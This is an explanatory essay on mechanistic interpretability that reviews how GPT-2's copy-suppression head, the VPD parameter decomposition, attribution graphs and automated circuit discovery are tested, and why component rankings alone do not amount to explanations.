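A test by McDougall and colleagues suggests that the head responds to what the model predicts and not merely to repetition. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might have just been attending to earlier copies of the current token. To check this, they replaced the prediction in the query with an input token, and the match became much weaker.

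The weights thus provided evidence about words that never ranked near the top, and a reason for the pattern in the words that did. But the calculation simplifies real activations by assuming that the query contains one clear prediction and that each earlier position contains information about only one token.

### Keeping only the claimed behaviour

An ordinary ablation removes the whole head, so it can't distinguish copy suppression from anything else the head does. McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that keeps copy suppression and removes the rest. It restricts the head in two ways:

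- *Attention:* at each position, the head keeps only what it reads from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly. Averages replace the rest.
- *Output:* from each earlier token, the head keeps only the part of its output that lowers that token's own logit.

They then compared the restricted head with a head whose direct effect they had replaced with its average:

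effect explained = 1 − average KL(original ‖ restricted) / average KL(original ‖ averaged)

The score is 1 if the discarded behaviour makes no difference and 0 if the restricted head is no better than the averaged one.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The score with both restrictions was 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of completions where averaging the head's output changed the prediction most. The overall score covers completions from the whole ranking, unlike the 80 per cent figure.

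The figure of 76.9 per cent can overstate how much of the head's effect on the logits remains under the restrictions, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the restrictions remove the same share of that effect at every position, a remaining divergence of 23.1 per cent would mean that 48 per cent of the effect was missing, since 0.48² is about 0.231.

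Scores based on the loss fit this reading. McDougall and colleagues got a score of 45 per cent using the absolute change in loss at each completion, which grows roughly in proportion to the change in the logits, and 82 per cent using the net change in loss. The average change in loss behaves like a KL divergence if the model's probabilities are accurate.

McDougall and colleagues give another reason for the gap, and both explanations may be right. If the model assigns the correct token a very low probability, the head can change that token's logit, and therefore the loss, while hardly changing the KL divergence. The restricted head doesn't preserve such effects because it keeps only tokens that the model predicts strongly.

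They also applied the restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 had the highest score, as expected if the explanation is specific to it, but many other heads scored above 50 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a head can reach 50 per cent while keeping only 29 per cent of its effect on the logits. L10H7's lead over the other heads is therefore better evidence for copy suppression than its score alone.

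### What copy suppression explains and what it doesn't

Copy suppression explains the head's odd behaviour in the names task. Earlier heads copy the correct name from the sentence into the prediction, and L10H7 then suppresses it as it would any other copied token. If this is right, L10H7 should suppress the name less when those earlier heads are missing. When McDougall and colleagues removed them, L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the removed heads.

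The behaviour also appears on repeated sequences of random tokens, where L10H7, more than any other head in GPT-2 small, opposes the token that would continue the repetition. A label based on the names task alone, such as "works against the correct name", would give no reason to expect this.

The main gap is in explaining when the head acts and how strongly. The restricted ablation uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test what produces them. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each earlier token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This explained just 25 per cent of the head's effect.

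They improved the test by counting predictions of closely related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and by fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The score rose to only 61 per cent, so the query must contain something else that matters, but they don't know what it represents. In 39 of the 57 cases with the largest errors, the head attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that the test missed instances of copy suppression, not that the head has an unrelated second function.

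The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the one it attends to. In 42 per cent of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons".

The mechanism also doesn't show why training produced such a head. Removing L10H7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head may have formed because it corrects overconfidence. Or it may have formed because it stops earlier layers from copying too readily, with better calibration as a side effect.

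### Searching for mechanisms in every layer

Explaining every head this way would take a lot of work, and several heads may share one computation. *Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD) splits the model's weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq and Sharkey, who also worked on L3D, and their colleagues describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and apply it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

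VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents* plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads a single direction in the incoming activations and writes a single direction in the outgoing ones. VPD covers the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not the weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The decomposition has room for 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 are in use, and on average 205 matter at each position.

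A subcomponent's *causal importance* at a position is a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. As in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a separate network learns to estimate these values. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The separate network takes in the model's activations and estimates a causal importance g for every subcomponent at every position.
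2. The method chooses a *mask* between g and 1 for each subcomponent. If g is 1, the mask must be 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.
3. It multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, adds up the results to form new weights and runs the model with them.
4. It measures the KL divergence between the original output and the new one.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates to keep this divergence small, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. VPD draws *stochastic* masks at random from the allowed range, and finds *adversarial* masks by taking repeated gradient steps within that range to make the divergence as large as possible.

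### Why one score per component can mislead

The masks matter because components can depend on one another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the example of two components that can be removed together without changing the output, but not one at a time, for instance because their effects cancel. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers and adds a redundant pair, in which either component alone can supply the whole effect. Each entry is the pair's contribution to the logit of one output token.

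| | Cancelling pair | Redundant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0 | 3 |
| A removed | −3 | 3 |
| B removed | 3 | 3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either member of the cancelling pair alone has a large effect, although the pair contributes nothing overall. For the redundant pair, the effect is zero, although the model needs at least one member. Ablating both members of a pair together reverses these results, so no single number per component can fully represent either pair.

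Gradient rankings can mislead in a similar way. The slopes for the cancelling pair are large and opposite, so a ranking by absolute value would list A and B as important without showing that they cancel. If the redundant pair's combined effect has levelled off at 3, both slopes are zero and neither component appears in the ranking.

VPD assigns high causal importance to both members of a cancelling pair, A and B. Giving both an importance of 0 would require the output to stay the same for every combination of their masks, but removing B while keeping A changes the output. Removing them only together would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

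Random masks can miss much of this damage. Suppose 100 pairs of components act on the same logit, with one component in each pair contributing 0.1 and the other −0.1. Random masks would typically change the logit by about 0.4, because most of the errors average out. An adversary that kept every positive contribution and removed every negative one would change it by 10.

The requirement also rules out a trivial decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. Using only the matching component would give perfect results without explaining how the model works. VPD's masks can also partly or fully switch on the components for other texts, which would spoil the output.

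### How well the decomposition survives an adversary

With stochastic masks, the model's loss on new text rises from 2.71 to 2.84. This sounds small, but the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27 per cent of its training compute. Adversarial masks do far more damage, and the damage depends on how long the optimiser searches:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original output, in nats |
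|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so KL(original ‖ uniform) is at most 10.8 nats. If the table shows averages per position, the masks found after 160 steps make the model confidently wrong and much worse than one that treats every token as equally likely, even though they change only subcomponents that VPD rated at least partly removable.

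*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the decomposition as less robust than its developers would like, but argues that complete robustness might be the wrong goal. An adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects from otherwise idle parts of the model, as in the example of the 100 pairs. Requiring robustness to every such combination could mean rejecting a short and useful description of what the model does. The paper suggests aiming for robustness to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, but says that it lacks a fully satisfying way to set the threshold.

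### Two explanations of the same prediction

One case study in the paper examines the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once without.

The search without stochastic or adversarial masks found only six subcomponents, which form an appealing explanation. Four carry information associated with women from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other two respond to the verb and raise the logits of pronouns. The search with adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, and its strongest pathways were much the same. The table shows the probability of "her" when each set is tested with different masks.

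| Subcomponents kept | All others reduced as far as allowed | Stochastic masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents pass several reasonable tests. They are enough to produce the right word, "her", and they still produce it when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing the last subcomponent in the "princess" pathway from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". But the explanation fails when an adversary can choose how much of everything else to restore, because the six don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

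Even without an adversary, the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, so they must be leaving out something that normally lowers it. The larger set has the same problem, and under attack the probability it gives "her" is still below the full model's 0.586. The larger set is closer to a full account, but the researchers didn't try to interpret all 150 parts.

### Why an attribution graph is not an explanation of the computation

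The researchers traced these pathways with an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are subcomponents. Each arrow shows how strongly one subcomponent directly influences another on a particular text. An arrow's strength is the product of the source's activation, the source's causal importance, and the slope of the target's activation with respect to the source's.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that a full explanation of a model's computation should be an algorithm that produces the output from the input. Explaining an attribution graph doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can calculate the output from the graph alone. Its arrows show how much one node influences the next, but not the function that connects them.

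The same graph can fit a node that needs both inputs and a node for which either input is enough. Suppose a node has two inputs, x and y, both equal to 1 and both with a causal importance of 1. Whether the node adds or multiplies them, the slope for each input is 1, so each arrow has a strength of 1. But if x falls to 0, the sum is 1 and the product is 0.

The graph also inherits the weaknesses of gradients, including underestimates caused by saturated attention. The paper still presents it as useful for showing roughly where information flows. Its early analysis suggests that subcomponents inside MLPs may interact in fairly simple ways, which would make a full account more feasible.

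### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If researchers understand what a component does, they should be able to change it and predict the result. The VPD team tried this by editing the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" following an opening character such as ":". The colon has many other uses, so the edit had to change the prediction after a colon only where the colon began an emoticon.

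Six subcomponents in one MLP matrix respond to the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all elsewhere. One of them was edited to write the direction that raises the logit of "o" instead of its original direction. The edit worked, and a multiplier on the new direction controlled the strength of the effect.

This subcomponent's activation is negative where emoticons begin, so the researchers had to point the new direction away from "o" to make "o" more likely. Someone who knew the activation's size but not its sign could easily have made the model avoid "o" instead.

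They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model by training a small low-rank change to its weights. They measured how often each version predicted "o" in the right places and how much its other predictions changed, measured by KL divergence. LoRA with 947 training examples beat the manual edit near emoticons and on other text. LoRA with ten examples beat it near emoticons but did more damage on other text.

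The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The comparison with LoRA may also understate the decomposition's contribution, since they used the chosen subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples. The edit is mainly evidence about where the subcomponent acts, and provides little evidence about what it originally wrote, because the researchers replaced that part.

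### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Another way to test an explanation is to check it on text or tasks other than those that produced it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether the circuits that automated methods find are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. It studied six tasks in five language models, including addition, the names task and multiple-choice science questions.

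For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's parts using integrated gradients and *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a score that a set of rules passes back through the layers. The parts that ranked in the top tenth for at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They did this once for whole attention heads and MLP blocks and once for individual MLP neurons.

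Consistency is the share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop on that task from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
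| Specificity gap, in percentage points | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to their task. With integrated gradients, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Few neurons recurred from example to example, but removing those few usually hurt their own task much more than the others. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so switching to features didn't make the circuits both consistent and specific.

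High consistency can therefore come from parts that every task depends on. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests a general role.

The small gap of 0.7 points may partly reflect how much each ablation removed. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit with a tenth of them has about 23. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits found with integrated gradients. At that rate, the circuit would include more than 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many would ruin performance on almost any task, leaving little room for differences between circuits. Li and Subramani set the removed parts to zero, but their conclusions held when they used averages instead.

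They also tested removing the parts that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing the parts exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive parts did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself, or more.

The choice of method also had a large effect. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits). Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both came from integrated gradients. A circuit may therefore depend more on the ranking method than on the task.

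Li and Subramani point out that overlap need not be a failure, because a model may use the same machinery for many tasks, and this could help it generalise. In that case the shared parts deserve study, but a researcher shouldn't present them as the mechanism for one particular task.

### Tests for a proposed explanation

These cases suggest several tests for an explanation that began as a ranking:

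- *Try it on other positions.* The explanation should predict what the component does at random positions and in the middle of the ranking, including where it does harm.
- *Keep only the claimed behaviour.* If the explanation is right, little should change when the rest of the component's behaviour is gone. Other components should do worse under the same restriction.
- *Change the surrounding parts.* The explanation should hold when other supposedly irrelevant parts are partly or fully removed, in damaging combinations as well as random ones.
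- *Use another task as a control.* Removing the component should hurt the behaviour it supposedly serves more than unrelated behaviours, and more than removing a random set of the same size and type.
- *Predict something new.* The explanation should say in advance what will happen on a different kind of text or after an edit to the weights.

A component can pass some of these tests and fail others. The six subcomponents for "her" worked on a new sentence but failed when an adversary changed the rest of the model. McDougall and colleagues tested L10H7 across ordinary web text and compared it with other heads, but didn't search for damaging combinations of ablations.

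Some of this testing can be automated. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses language model agents to explain individual components. The agent must design an intervention to test its current hypothesis and write down the result it expects. Depending on the outcome, either the component counts as explained or the agent must look for a new hypothesis.

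Stating the expected result before a test makes it harder to fit an explanation to the data afterwards. But an agent that keeps testing new hypotheses will sometimes pass a weak test by luck. Reporting the number of rejected hypotheses and repeating the successful test on new texts would guard against this.

### The reply that rankings only suggest hypotheses

Researchers who publish ranked lists can reply that these tests are too demanding for a ranking. A list is an easy way to decide what to examine, and it doesn't have to be a finished explanation. The study of L10H7 supports this view, because a ranking led to a good hypothesis and stronger tests followed. Li and Subramani also think circuit discovery can still be useful if researchers are more careful about what they claim.

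The reply is a good defence of making the lists, but the choice of ranking still affects which hypotheses people consider. Ranking by how much a head lowers the loss highlights the cases where it helps. The names task had highlighted L10H7's opposition to the correct answer, which made a general behaviour look peculiar to that task. A redundant component may never appear near the top of any list, so no one would form a hypothesis about it.

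Researchers could also measure how often a ranking suggests a hypothesis that survives testing. They could write a hypothesis for each component in a random sample, test them all and report how many survive. Chrisman and colleagues did not test the readings that L3D's lists suggest for the story model, so their survival rate is unknown. Even one success in ten might justify the small amount of compute that the lists require, but readers would then have good reason to doubt any untested label.
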